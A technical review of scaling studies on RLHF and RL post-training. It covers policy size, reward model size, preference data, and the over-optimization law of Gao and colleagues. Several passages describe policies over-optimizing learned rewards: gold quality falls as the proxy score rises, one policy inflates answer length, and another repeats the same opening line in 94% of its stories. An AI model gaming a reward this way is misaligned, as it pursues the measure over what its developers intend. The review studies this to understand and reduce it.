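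In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the larger of two policies gained less from optimization. They used a 6B reward model in place of human labelers and treated its score as the gold reward. They then optimized 1.2B and 6B policies against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, and the gold score of the 6B policy rose less from its start to its peak. They saw a similar pattern when they optimized against a 3B reward model. The gold reward isn't capped at 100% like a benchmark score, so the smaller gain isn't simply due to the larger policy starting closer to a maximum score.

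The larger policy did not over-optimize sooner, though. Both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Over this fivefold range of sizes, there was little sign that a more capable policy is better at finding the reward model's mistakes.

### Side effects on benchmarks

RLHF can also change a model's scores on tests unrelated to the reward. Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven standard tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. RLHF lowered the average for small models. For the 13B and 52B models, it raised the average when the prompts had no worked examples and left it about the same when the prompts included them. They warned that studies using only small models could mislead researchers about large ones, and suggested that the results differ with size partly because larger models forget less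 of their earlier training during fine-tuning.

InstructGPT's scores do not fit that pattern. Ouyang and colleagues trained one set of models with plain RLHF and another by alternating the RL updates with ordinary next-token training on pretraining text. The table shows the difference in points between each model and the GPT-3 model of the same size, using prompts with no worked examples. The differences include the effect of supervised fine-tuning as well as RL.

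| Test and training method | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading), plain RLHF | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 |
| SQuADv2, with pretraining text | −6.5 | −11.4 | −4.5 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic), plain RLHF | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 |
| DROP, with pretraining text | −3.0 | −9.3 | −12.3 |
| French to English, plain RLHF | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 |
| French to English, with pretraining text | −4.9 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
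| HellaSwag (common sense), plain RLHF | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| HellaSwag, with pretraining text | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Plain RLHF lowered the largest model's scores the most on the two reading tests. On SQuADv2, the three GPT-3 models scored 52, 59 and 64, from smallest to largest, while the tuned models scored 45, 47 and 44, so the advantage of size nearly disappeared. Answer format may account for part of the drop. Both tests score answers by their overlap with a short reference answer, so a model can lose points for a correct answer written in full sentences. HellaSwag, where the model only chooses between given endings, shows no such trend. With pretraining text mixed into RLHF, the larger models gained more on that test.

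Truthfulness scores depended even more on the details of the test. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, plain RLHF raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 33 points at 1.3B, 39 at 6B and 50 at 175B. When the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the gains shrank with size, from 57 points at 1.3B to 44 at 6B and 35 at 175B. With this prompt, 94% of the 175B model's answers were true, but many were refusals to comment. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, RLHF improved Bai and colleagues' larger models more than their smaller ones.

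These benchmark changes therefore poorly measure the preference gain. RLHF training can make labelers like a model's answers more while lowering its test score, and the size of the drop can depend on the test's answer format.

### A shrinking gain on reasoning benchmarks

Hou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that large policies gain less. They trained policies of about 9B, 32B and 200B parameters from GLM4, a model family developed by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The training data was about 40% general chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. A single reward model scored all three, so even the rewards for mathematics and code were learned.

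In each round of training, the policy answered 1,024 prompts, and in most runs it answered each one several times. The researchers then split the answers into eight equal batches and made one gradient update on each. Most experiments used PPO, with GRPO as a comparison. For GRPO, they shrank the negative rewards, which made training more stable.

Hou and colleagues varied the policy's size while holding the reward model and training strategy fixed. With a 32B reward model, the average gain fell steadily from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 points for the 200B policy. The gain also shrank for larger policies with a 200B reward model. They call this "inverse scaling", but the term applies only to the gain, as RLHF still improved the 200B policy.

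The study measured the gain as the average change in accuracy on MATH (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The size comparison didn't include people's preferences between answers or the study's own benchmark for general chat quality. The result is therefore evidence about how a learned reward affects reasoning accuracy, and it could hold even if people noticed as much improvement in the bigger model's replies as in the smaller model's.

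The larger policy may have gained less because it had less room to improve. The 9B SFT model scored 48.2% on MATH, 21.0% on LiveCodeBench and 27.8% on GPQA, an average of 32.3%. It got 67.7% of answers wrong on average, so its 4.4-point gain removed about 6.5% of its errors. For a 1.9-point gain to remove the same share, the 200B model would have had to start with an average score of about 71%.

The table covers several possible starting scores for the 200B policy. The last column converts the gain to Elo points by treating accuracy as if it were a win rate.

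| Policy and starting score | Gain in points | Errors removed | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, from 32.3% | 4.4 | 6.5% | 34 |
| 200B, if from 50% | 1.9 | 3.8% | 13 |
| 200B, if from 60% | 1.9 | 4.8% | 14 |
| 200B, if from 71% | 1.9 | 6.6% | 16 |
| 200B, if from 88% | 1.9 | 15.8% | 34 |

With an average of 71%, the 200B SFT model would probably have beaten the best general chat models of 2024 on these three tests. On the Elo scale, the model would have needed to start near 88% for its gain to match the 9B policy's. Limited room for improvement may explain some of the decline, but probably not all of it.

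The reward model may also have been too weak for the larger policies. As a policy improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to spot, and the reward carries less information about which of its answers is best. Bai and colleagues saw this kind of effect in their data. Their final reward model for the 52B policy predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for answers from their earliest models, 70% for better answers and 67% for answers from their RLHF models.

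That explanation fits Hou and colleagues' results only if size was not the reward model's main weakness, since the decline persisted with a 200B reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same noisy labels can still reproduce their errors. A reward model much smaller than the policy can also work well, at least as measured by human preference. Ouyang and colleagues trained even their 175B policy with a 6B reward model, and labelers strongly preferred its outputs to GPT-3's.

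Using the same training strategy at every size could also have disadvantaged the large policy. The best learning rate usually differs between small and large models. Stiennon and colleagues halved theirs between 1.3B and 6.7B, and Ouyang and colleagues ran a separate, much narrower search for their 175B model because each run took so much compute. If Hou and colleagues chose settings that suited the 9B model, which they used for most of their experiments, poor tuning would explain some of the lost gain at 200B.

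Finally, the comparison rests on few runs, with only three policy sizes and two reward models. The researchers scored one answer per question. If each benchmark had 500 questions, the 2.5-point difference between the two gains could have a standard error of up to 2.4 points from sampling alone. The real error is probably smaller, because each model answered the same questions before and after RLHF. A similar decline also appeared with both reward models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

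The finding is some evidence that a fixed RLHF recipe may improve reasoning less in a larger policy. It is much weaker evidence for a general law that large models benefit less from human feedback. Gao and colleagues' experiment also suggests that larger policies benefit less, but it had only two policy sizes, and Bai and colleagues' human ratings, which cover a far wider range of sizes, do not show a decline.

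### Larger policies and over-optimization

A more recent experiment followed policies of different sizes through training, so it shows when each one peaked. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters to write short stories. The feedback came from generative reward models, language models that compare two stories and write a verdict. Some of these judges gave only the verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. In the comparison of policy sizes, every judge had 4B parameters.

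The training method was online DPO (direct preference optimization) rather than PPO or GRPO. The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and the update reduces the loss

−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

where π is the probability that the policy gives to a story, π_ref is the reference model's probability and σ is the logistic function. This raises the chosen story's probability relative to the rejected one's. The method uses no numerical reward, advantage or critic, so its scaling behavior may differ from that of the policy-gradient methods in the other studies.

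A separate 32B model, rather than people, compared the policies' stories to produce the gold Elo ratings. Raychev and colleagues had trained it on votes for human-written stories on Reddit. Its choices matched the votes 79% of the time on stories it had not seen.

| Policy | Peak Elo, verdict-only judge | Peak Elo, reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1,013 | 1,048 |
| 4B | 1,488 | about 1,353 |
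| 8B | 1,736 | about 1,434 |

Larger policies reached higher peaks with both verdict-only and reasoning judges. With verdict-only judges, the 8B policy's lead over the 4B policy corresponds to winning about 81% of comparisons. In a fit across all their combinations of policy and judge size, Raychev and colleagues associate each doubling of policy size with a gain of about 176 Elo points under verdict-only judges and 119 under reasoning judges. The fit estimates six coefficients from only 16 training runs, so these numbers describe this experiment but are weak grounds for predicting the effect of another doubling.

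These ratings measure each policy's quality after training, which depends on both its starting quality and how much it improved. An 8B model presumably writes better stories than a 0.6B model before any DPO. The table therefore doesn't conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding, since a larger policy can end up with a higher rating even if it improves less.

The timing of the peaks also differed. With a verdict-only judge, the 8B policy peaked at step 450 of about 460. With a reasoning judge, it peaked around step 130 and then declined. The 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end. After its peak, the 4B policy's rating from its own judge kept rising while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501 (on a different Elo scale from the table's), a clear case of over-optimization. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues did not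 test that explanation directly.

Gao and colleagues found that both of their policies peaked at about the same KL divergence, which seems to contradict this result, but Raychev and colleagues measured their peaks in training steps. If the 8B policy moved away from its starting point faster, it could have peaked after fewer steps at a similar KL divergence. The KL measurements from the story-writing experiment are too unreliable to check this, and the two studies also differ in training method and type of judge.

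A policy can also get high ratings from a learned evaluator despite problems that a person would notice at once. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy with a 4B verdict-only judge, and at the policy's peak, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The evaluator compares stories two at a time, so it cannot penalize a policy for writing nearly the same story for everyone. A human reader who saw several of the stories might rate the policy much lower. Each setting also had only one training run, so the exact peak times are uncertain.

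The early peak still affects comparisons between policy sizes. If researchers stop training every policy after the same number of steps, a large policy may already be declining while a small one is still improving, so the comparison will understate the large policy's peak gain. Comparing each policy at its own peak avoids this but requires a gold score reliable enough to identify the peak.

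## Policy size when answers can be checked

In the largest study of policy size with verifiable rewards, bigger policies learned faster, which points the opposite way from Hou and colleagues' result. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train 63 models on about 50,000 mathematics problems. At each of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, they trained both the base model, which has had only pretraining, and the instruct model, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. They ran each configuration three times.

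### A power law for the error rate

Tan and colleagues measured the error rate L, the share of 500 held-out problems that the policy got wrong. The problems came from the same collection as the training data. They fitted this law:

log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N)

X is the amount of compute or the amount of training data, and N is the policy's number of parameters. On logarithmic axes, each policy follows a straight line. E(N) sets the line's height and k(N) its slope, which measures how quickly the error rate falls. The slope increases with size but approaches a limit:

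k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

K_max is the slope k that an infinitely large policy would have, and N₀ is the size at which a policy has half that slope. For the base models, with X as compute, one fit gave a K_max of 0.135 and an N₀ of 13.1B. These values give a k of about 0.047 for a 7B policy and 0.114 for a 72B policy.

Doubling compute multiplies the error rate by 2^(−k), which removes 3.2% of the 7B policy's errors and 7.6% of the 72B policy's. At error rates of 66% and 39%, roughly where the two base models ended, those cuts are 2.1 and 3.0 percentage points. The larger policy gains more on either measure, but doubling its run takes about ten times as much extra compute if both policies have processed the same number of tokens.

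Tan and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the models up to 32B and predicting the slope at 72B. For the base models, they predicted 0.122, close to the 0.114 from the fit to early training. The law has no formula for E(N), so fits to the smaller models can be used to predict how quickly the 72B policy improves but not how good it is. Every fit explained more than 99% of the variation in the data. This is less impressive than it sounds because average error rates ranged from 94% at 0.5B to 44% at 72B, and an equation with a separate E(N) for each size captures most of that range whatever the slopes are.

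The researchers repeated the experiment on four Llama 3 instruct models from 1B to 70B. The same equations fitted well, but the limit K_max was 0.089, compared with 0.128 for the Qwen instruct models. Doubling compute removes about 5% of the 70B Llama policy's errors and 2.5% of the 8B policy's. Tan and colleagues conclude that the RL process, rather than the base model, governs the scaling. The fact that the same equations fit both families supports that, but Llama's lower K_max suggests that pretraining still has a large effect on how much a policy gains.

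The choice of problems may also explain part of the small policies' slow progress. Even after RL, the 0.5B base model solved only 7% of the held-out problems. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight answers will all be wrong 66% of the time, and GRPO then gets no training signal from that problem. At a 40% success rate, all eight are wrong less than 2% of the time. On easier problems, small policies would get a useful signal more often, and large ones would have less left to learn.

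### Slower gains beyond 32B

The fitted slope rises from 0.070 at 14B to 0.096 at 32B and 0.114 at 72B. More than doubling the policy's size from 32B to 72B increases the slope by only 19%, and no further increase in size could add more than 18%. Despite its lower slope, the 32B base model would gain 3.0 percentage points from a doubling of compute at its final error rate of 46%, the same as the 72B model.

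This leveling-off is uncertain because 72B is the only Qwen size above 32B and the formula assumes a limit exists. Estimates of N₀ for the Qwen models also range from 11.5B to 28.3B, depending on the type of model and the data used in the fit. The slopes within the tested range are much better established than the limit.

Early in training, the 32B policy outperformed the 72B policy at equal compute. The same compute lets the 32B policy train on about 2.25 times as many tokens, which at first outweighs the larger policy's faster learning per problem. When both policies trained on the same amount of data, the larger one did better. A developer with little compute for RL and plenty of problems could therefore do better with the 32B model, even though the 72B model eventually outperforms it.

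The improvement barely extended beyond mathematics. Scores rose on other mathematics tests, from grade-school to competition problems, but stayed nearly flat on HumanEval (programming) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). On logic puzzles, some of the larger policies got worse during training, most clearly the 14B ones. The law describes how policies improve at the kind of task they train on, and a larger policy's steeper slope is not evidence that it improves more broadly.

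### A larger mixture-of-experts policy

Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, using their ScaleRL recipe and verifiable mathematics rewards. Scout's fitted ceiling was 0.710, compared with 0.610 for the standard 8B run and 0.645 for the 8B run with large batches. It outperformed the 8B policy with one sixth of the RL compute. A curve fitted to Scout's first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted its progress up to 45,000.

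It is hard to say how much larger Scout is, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only some of them. Its label, 17B×16, means that each token uses 17B parameters and that the model has 16 experts. The total is about 109B parameters, less than the product of those two numbers, because the experts share the rest of the network.

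Scout is therefore about twice as large as the 8B policy by active parameters and about 14 times as large by total parameters. The active count largely determines the arithmetic per token, while the total determines how much memory the model needs and affects how much it can learn in pretraining. Performance would appear to rise much more steeply with size if plotted against active parameters instead of total parameters. Tan and colleagues tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so we can't tell from their law which count to use.

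Scout's S-shaped curve was less steep than the standard 8B run's, and Scout took 4,242 GPU-hours to make half its eventual gain, compared with 2,542 for the 8B run. Its advantage came from a higher ceiling and perhaps a higher starting point. If Scout's pass rate was already 0.10 higher before RL, both runs had the same possible gain. The one-sixth figure may also partly reflect a higher starting point, since a policy that starts higher needs less RL to reach a given score.

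Size affected stability too. Scout exceeded the length limit in fewer than 2% of its answers throughout training, well below the 10% to 15% that often destabilized other runs. But when runs with the GSPO loss broke down, restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the 8B policy's run but not Scout's.

### The best size for game-playing agents

RL research outside language models offers a cleaner way to find the best policy size for a given amount of compute. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks, without pretraining, to play the video games Starpilot (a space shooter) and Craftax (a survival game with dungeons). They used A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together, and the rewards came from the games.

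At each compute budget, the researchers trained networks of several sizes and estimated which size performed best. The best size, measured in operations per game frame, grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax. With ten times as much compute, the best network was about 2.7 times as large and trained on about 3.7 times as many frames. At ten times the largest budget used to fit these power laws, the predicted size was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but both predicted sizes performed almost as well as the best ones.

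In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at a compute budget of 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and won again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the agents were replacing one skill with another. They first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting as they learned to enter the dungeon. On this account, switching skills needs little extra capacity, so the smaller agent benefited more because it saw more frames for the same compute.

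The game agents behind these exponents learned everything during RL, so the law covers all their training compute. A language model has already learned most of what it knows in pretraining, and a larger one usually starts RL with better answers, so the exponents are not a guide to choosing a language model for RL. The idea that the best size depends on the budget does carry over, and it fits the early lead of the 32B Qwen policy over the 72B one.

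### Tülu 3 at three sizes

The research institute Ai2 applied RL with verifiable rewards to Tülu 3 models of 8B, 70B and 405B parameters, all built on Llama 3.1. *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that RL improved MATH scores more at 405B than at the smaller sizes. The table shows each model's scores before and after the RL stage, which followed supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

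| Policy | MATH | MATH errors removed | GSM8K (grade-school math) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 42.0 → 43.7 | 3% | 84.3 → 87.6 | 81.1 → 82.4 |
| 70B | 62.3 → 63.0 | 2% | 93.5 → 93.5 | 82.6 → 83.2 |
| 405B | 59.9 → 67.3 | 18% | 94.2 → 95.5 | 85.0 → 86.0 |

The 405B policy gained by far the most on MATH, but the 8B policy gained the most on the other two tests. The 70B policy gained the least on all three, so the gain does not consistently rise or fall with size. The 70B policy may have gained the least on GSM8K because it had little room to improve, but that does not explain its result on MATH, where it and the 405B policy started with similar scores.

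The training differed too much between sizes for a fair comparison. Ai2 trained the 405B policy only on MATH problems, while the smaller policies also trained on grade-school problems and instructions with checkable requirements. The 70B policy changed little from its starting point, probably because of a low learning rate. At 405B, the DPO stage had lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, so nearly half of the RL gain only made up for that drop. On the other hand, Ai2 ran out of compute while the 405B policy was still improving, and used a critic of only 8B parameters to save compute. These results show that RL can still help a very large policy considerably, but they are poor evidence of a trend with policy size.

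### Why larger policies gain less in one study and more in another

Hou and colleagues found that the average gain on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 points at 9B to 1.9 at 200B. Scout's higher ceiling doesn't contradict this, since Scout may also have started higher. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) shows that a larger model can score higher on mathematics without gaining more from RL. In its experiments on partly pretrained models, a 4B policy started higher than a 1B policy but gained no more. Adding mathematics text to the 1B model's pretraining increased the gain from RL much more than making the model larger did.

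The slope k(N) isn't a direct measure of the total gain either. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit the S-shaped curve to the error rate, with the amount of training data, D, in place of compute:

L(N, D) = F(N) + λ(N) / (1 + (D / D₀)^β)

F(N) is the lowest error rate the policy can approach, λ(N) is the largest possible gain, and D₀ is the midpoint. At the midpoint, the slope on logarithmic axes is

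(β / 2) / (1 + 2F / λ)

Suppose two policies can each gain 20 points, but one will end with a 70% error rate and the other with 30%. With the same β, the slope k is twice as steep for the better policy. Larger policies have a lower final error rate F, so k could increase with size even if the gain doesn't.

The same appendix makes it possible to check the gain itself. It estimates λ for the base models from the first 30% of their training steps:

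| Base model | Pass rate after RL | Largest possible gain, λ |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 18% | 7 points |
| 7B | 34% | 19 points |
| 14B | 45% | 25 points |
| 32B | 54% | 33 points |
| 72B | 61% | 31 points |

Measured this way, the gain rises steeply up to 32B and then dips slightly. The choice of measure may therefore explain why the studies disagree above 32B, where neither finds that larger policies gain more percentage points. But it cannot explain why they disagree between roughly 7B and 32B, where the possible gain rose from 19 to 33 points in one study while the measured gain fell in the other.

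One possible reason is that Hou and colleagues began with policies that had already had supervised fine-tuning, while the table covers base models, which can make quick gains by learning to reason at length or put the answer in the required format. But Tan and colleagues' instruct models, which had already had such training, also learned faster at larger sizes, with k rising from 0.037 at 7B to 0.103 at 72B. Starting accuracy may still matter. If the 72B base model made nearly all of its possible gain, it started with a pass rate of about 30%, so it had plenty of room to improve. Testing policies of different sizes from the same starting accuracy, perhaps on problems chosen separately for each size, would help separate the effects of size and starting accuracy.

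The studies also used different tests. Tan and colleagues' held-out problems closely resembled the training problems, while Hou and colleagues' average also included science questions from outside the main training domains. If larger policies gain more on familiar problems but no more on unfamiliar ones, the broader average would understate their advantage on familiar problems, but this alone would not make the average gain shrink as policies get larger.

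The reward is the most plausible explanation for the remaining conflict. If a reward model misjudges 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the policy is right half the time, 90% of the answers marked wrong are wrong. If the policy is right 90% of the time, only half of the answers marked wrong are wrong, so the reward penalizes as many correct answers as wrong ones. Correct answers still score higher on average, but the updates are noisier. The same reward model can therefore be less useful to a stronger policy, even if the remaining mistakes are no harder to spot. An accurate automatic check avoids this problem.

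However, the gain doesn't always shrink as the policy grows when the reward is learned or subjective. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded answers by comparing them in pairs against written criteria, without automatically checking correctness. The trained policies' win rate against their own base models rose from 54.6% at 0.6B to 75.2% at 14B, or from about 32 to 193 Elo points. The method relies on models being better at judging answers than at writing them, and earlier research found that this advantage grows with model size. If the judgments improved along with the policy, the result is compatible with a gain that shrinks under a fixed reward model.

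Training settings could also explain the opposite trends, but this hasn't been tested. Tan and colleagues also used one recipe, including the learning rate, for all policies from 0.5B to 72B. The trends could differ if the recipe in one study happened to suit small policies and the recipe in the other suited large ones.

None of these studies trained the same policies on the same prompts with both an automatic check and a fixed reward model. An experiment that did this, tuned the learning rate at each size, and reported scores before and after RL would show directly whether the type of reward causes the disagreement.

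## Reward model size and preference data

With a learned reward, the quality of the reward model limits how much a policy can gain from further training. Suppose that a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error vary equally from answer to answer. Answers that score two points above average are then, on average, only one point better than average, because choosing high scorers also selects lucky errors. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the share of a gain in score that is real is

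Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

A better reward model makes smaller errors, so more of the gain in score reflects better answers. In this simple account, which Gao and colleagues use to explain part of over-optimization, a higher score always brings some real improvement. Quality falls only if something else goes wrong, for example if the reward model keeps rewarding length after the answers have become far too long.

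### The over-optimization law

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022 in their synthetic setup, with the 6B gold reward model in place of people. Its scores decided which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those pairs, and PPO then trained a 1.2B policy against each of them with no KL penalty. The gold reward followed

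gold reward = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and log is the natural logarithm. The gold reward starts at zero, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficient β determines how quickly the gain per unit of d shrinks. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d is roughly proportional to the length of the run.

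The slope of this curve is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero, and the gold reward peaks, when log d = α/β − 1, which gives

d_peak = e^(α/β − 1)

peak gold reward = β × d_peak

At x times the peak distance, the policy has x(1 − log x) of its maximum gain. A run that stops at half the peak distance has 85% of the maximum, one that stops at twice the distance has 61%, and one that stops at 2.7 times has no gain left. When the location of the peak is uncertain, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor.

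The formula cannot be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried forms without this flaw, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. For best-of-N sampling, they found a different law, d × (α − βd). They chose it using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. They did not test the RL law as strictly.

### How the coefficients change

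For RL, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. Invented values of β, with α fixed at 1, show what this implies:

| β | Gain at a KL divergence of 4 | KL divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 7 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 1.45 | 20 | 1.79 |
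| 0.3 | 1.58 | 106 | 3.09 |

At a KL divergence of 4, the best of these reward models gives a gain about 20% larger than the worst. When each is measured at its peak, the best model's gain is more than twice the worst's. A better reward model helps mostly in long runs, so a short comparison will understate its value.

More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization, but the coefficients changed less regularly with data than with reward model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat guessing, and repeating the data did not help. Guessing gives a preference-prediction loss of 0.693. Reward models reached 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. Larger reward models improved faster above the threshold but did not need much less data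 to reach it, which contradicted some of the team's other internal results.

Collecting new labels during training should help too. If a developer divides a run into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the law predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. This extra term multiplies both the peak distance and the peak gain by k. Those increases can't continue indefinitely, and they depend on α and β staying the same in every round. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

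### How well the law has held up

The experiments used GPT-3 models, with a reward model providing the gold reward. The synthetic labels had no noise, unlike labels from real people, who disagree with one another. The proxy and gold models also came from the same family, so they may have shared mistakes that the gold score could not reveal. The setup also leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what they actually want.

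Later work found the same rise and fall in other methods, but its data cannot single out the logarithmic form of the RL law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods such as DPO, which need no separate reward model, and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The RL law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, which has the same form as the best-of-N law, fitted about equally well.

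The effect of a KL penalty has varied more. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold reward at a given distance. Raychev and colleagues found that weakening the equivalent restraint in their online DPO runs, from β = 0.1 to 0.002 (a different β from the one in the law), raised the peak gold rating from about 378 to 1,122 Elo. With that judge and length of training, strong restraint prevented real improvements.

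### Reward model size in full training runs

Hou and colleagues trained 9B and 32B reward models on the same data. The table shows the 9B policy's average score on five benchmarks after PPO with each reward model. Its average before PPO was 50.7.

| Reward model | 4 samples per prompt | 16 samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9B | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |

With four samples per prompt, replacing the 9B reward model with the 32B one added 1.2 points. Keeping the 9B model and quadrupling the samples added only 0.7. By the operation counts used earlier, the larger reward model adds about a quarter to the compute of a PPO run with a 9B critic, excluding the compute needed to train the reward model itself, whereas quadrupling the samples quadruples the compute.

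The average includes MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and training with the 32B reward model lowered the MMLU score. On the other four benchmarks, which test mathematics, science and programming, the larger reward model led by 1.6 points with four samples and 1.1 with sixteen.

On AlignBench, the study's test of general chat quality and its closest measure of human preference, the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one overfitted the noise in the preference labels. *WorldPM* (2025) found a similar split when it trained preference models from 1.5B to 72B parameters on 15 million comparisons from public forums. Larger models were better at detecting deceptive features and judging questions with definite answers, but accuracy on subjective preferences showed no trend with size. The scaling comparison measured the accuracy of the models' judgments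 and did not involve training policies.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA found in *Nemotron-Cascade* that larger reward models helped with chat. They trained reward models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters on 82,000 preference pairs and used each to train the same 7B policy with GRPO. They tested the policies on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. The policy trained with the 72B reward model had the highest style-adjusted score. The policy trained with the 7B reward model scored much lower with the adjustment than without it, because it had raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B reward model.

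The benefit extended to mathematics, even though the RLHF prompts contained none. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, was about 3% higher with the 72B reward model than with the 7B one. On programming benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%.

Large reward models also made training more stable. With the 7B reward model, training with a basic recipe began to collapse after about 350 steps. Averaging the loss differently and limiting extreme rewards, on top of a KL penalty, extended this to 950 steps and raised the ArenaHard score from 46.6 to 50.8. When Wang and colleagues trained an 8B policy with the 72B reward model, it did not need those measures, scoring 91.0 without them and 90.0 with them. A developer who saves compute with a small reward model may therefore use some of it on extra tuning and failed runs.

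Even the 72B reward model clearly failed to capture some aspects of answer quality. RLHF with it raised one 8B model's ArenaHard score by 18 points but lowered its score on IFEval, which automatically checks whether answers obey precise instructions, by 21 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop partly to a conflict between the qualities people like and strict constraints. They reversed it with a later round of RL with verifiable rewards. They also left mathematics prompts out of RLHF because including them had lowered the AIME score by 2%.

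### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev and colleagues varied the judge from 0.6B to 14B parameters while training a 4B policy to write stories. The table shows the highest gold rating the policy reached with each of the larger judges.

| Judge | Peak Elo, verdict-only judge | Peak Elo, reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1,488 | about 1,353 |
| 8B | 1,549 | 1,507 |
| 14B | 1,719 | 1,451 |

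Making a judge larger than the policy it trains can be worthwhile. Increasing a verdict-only judge from 4B to 14B raised the peak score by 231 points, equivalent to winning 79% of comparisons. With reasoning judges, scaling to 8B gave most of the benefit.

In the fit to all 16 runs, doubling the judge's size is associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size is associated with a larger gain than this for verdict-only judges and about the same gain for reasoning judges. When the policy and judge had 12B parameters in total, an 8B policy with a 4B judge did better than a 4B policy with an 8B judge if the judge gave only verdicts, but worse if it reasoned. These comparisons do not hold compute constant, since reasoning judges generate many more tokens.

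None of these studies used human ratings to compare policies trained with different sizes of reward model. Hou and colleagues' AlignBench result, which favors the smaller reward model, compares only two sizes, and their reward models had to learn mathematics and code as well as chat preferences. The other two studies tested wider ranges of sizes, which makes it more likely that a larger reward model usually helps with chat, provided that the preference labels are good enough. Larger reward models also improved reasoning in both studies that tested it, most clearly in mathematics.

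### Why the more accurate judge can be the worse teacher

Developers usually choose a reward model by its static accuracy, which is how often it picks the better answer in a fixed set of comparisons. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, reasoning judges were more accurate than verdict-only judges at every size. But policies trained with verdict-only judges reached higher peaks in seven of eight matched settings, and their peaks were 126 Elo points higher on average across all eight. By the end of training, these policies had fallen an average of 60 points from their peaks, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges.

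A more accurate version of the same judge can also train a worse policy. The researchers saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the version from step 300, with 82.3%.

Training the judge was still worthwhile overall. With a trained 4B verdict-only judge, the policy peaked at 961 points, about twice the 476 it reached with the off-the-shelf judge. With reasoning judges, the peaks were 803 for the trained judge and 542 for the off-the-shelf one, but by step 460 the policy with the trained judge had fallen below the policy with the off-the-shelf judge.

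The advantage of verdict-only judges may come partly from the evaluator. The gold judge was also a verdict-only Qwen3 model with the same kind of training, so it may have shared those judges' preferences. As a check, Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare stories from the best version of each policy. It preferred the policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 63%), which is consistent with no difference. The check covered only 4B and 14B judges and did not compare the two sizes with each other, so it doesn't show whether larger judges are better.

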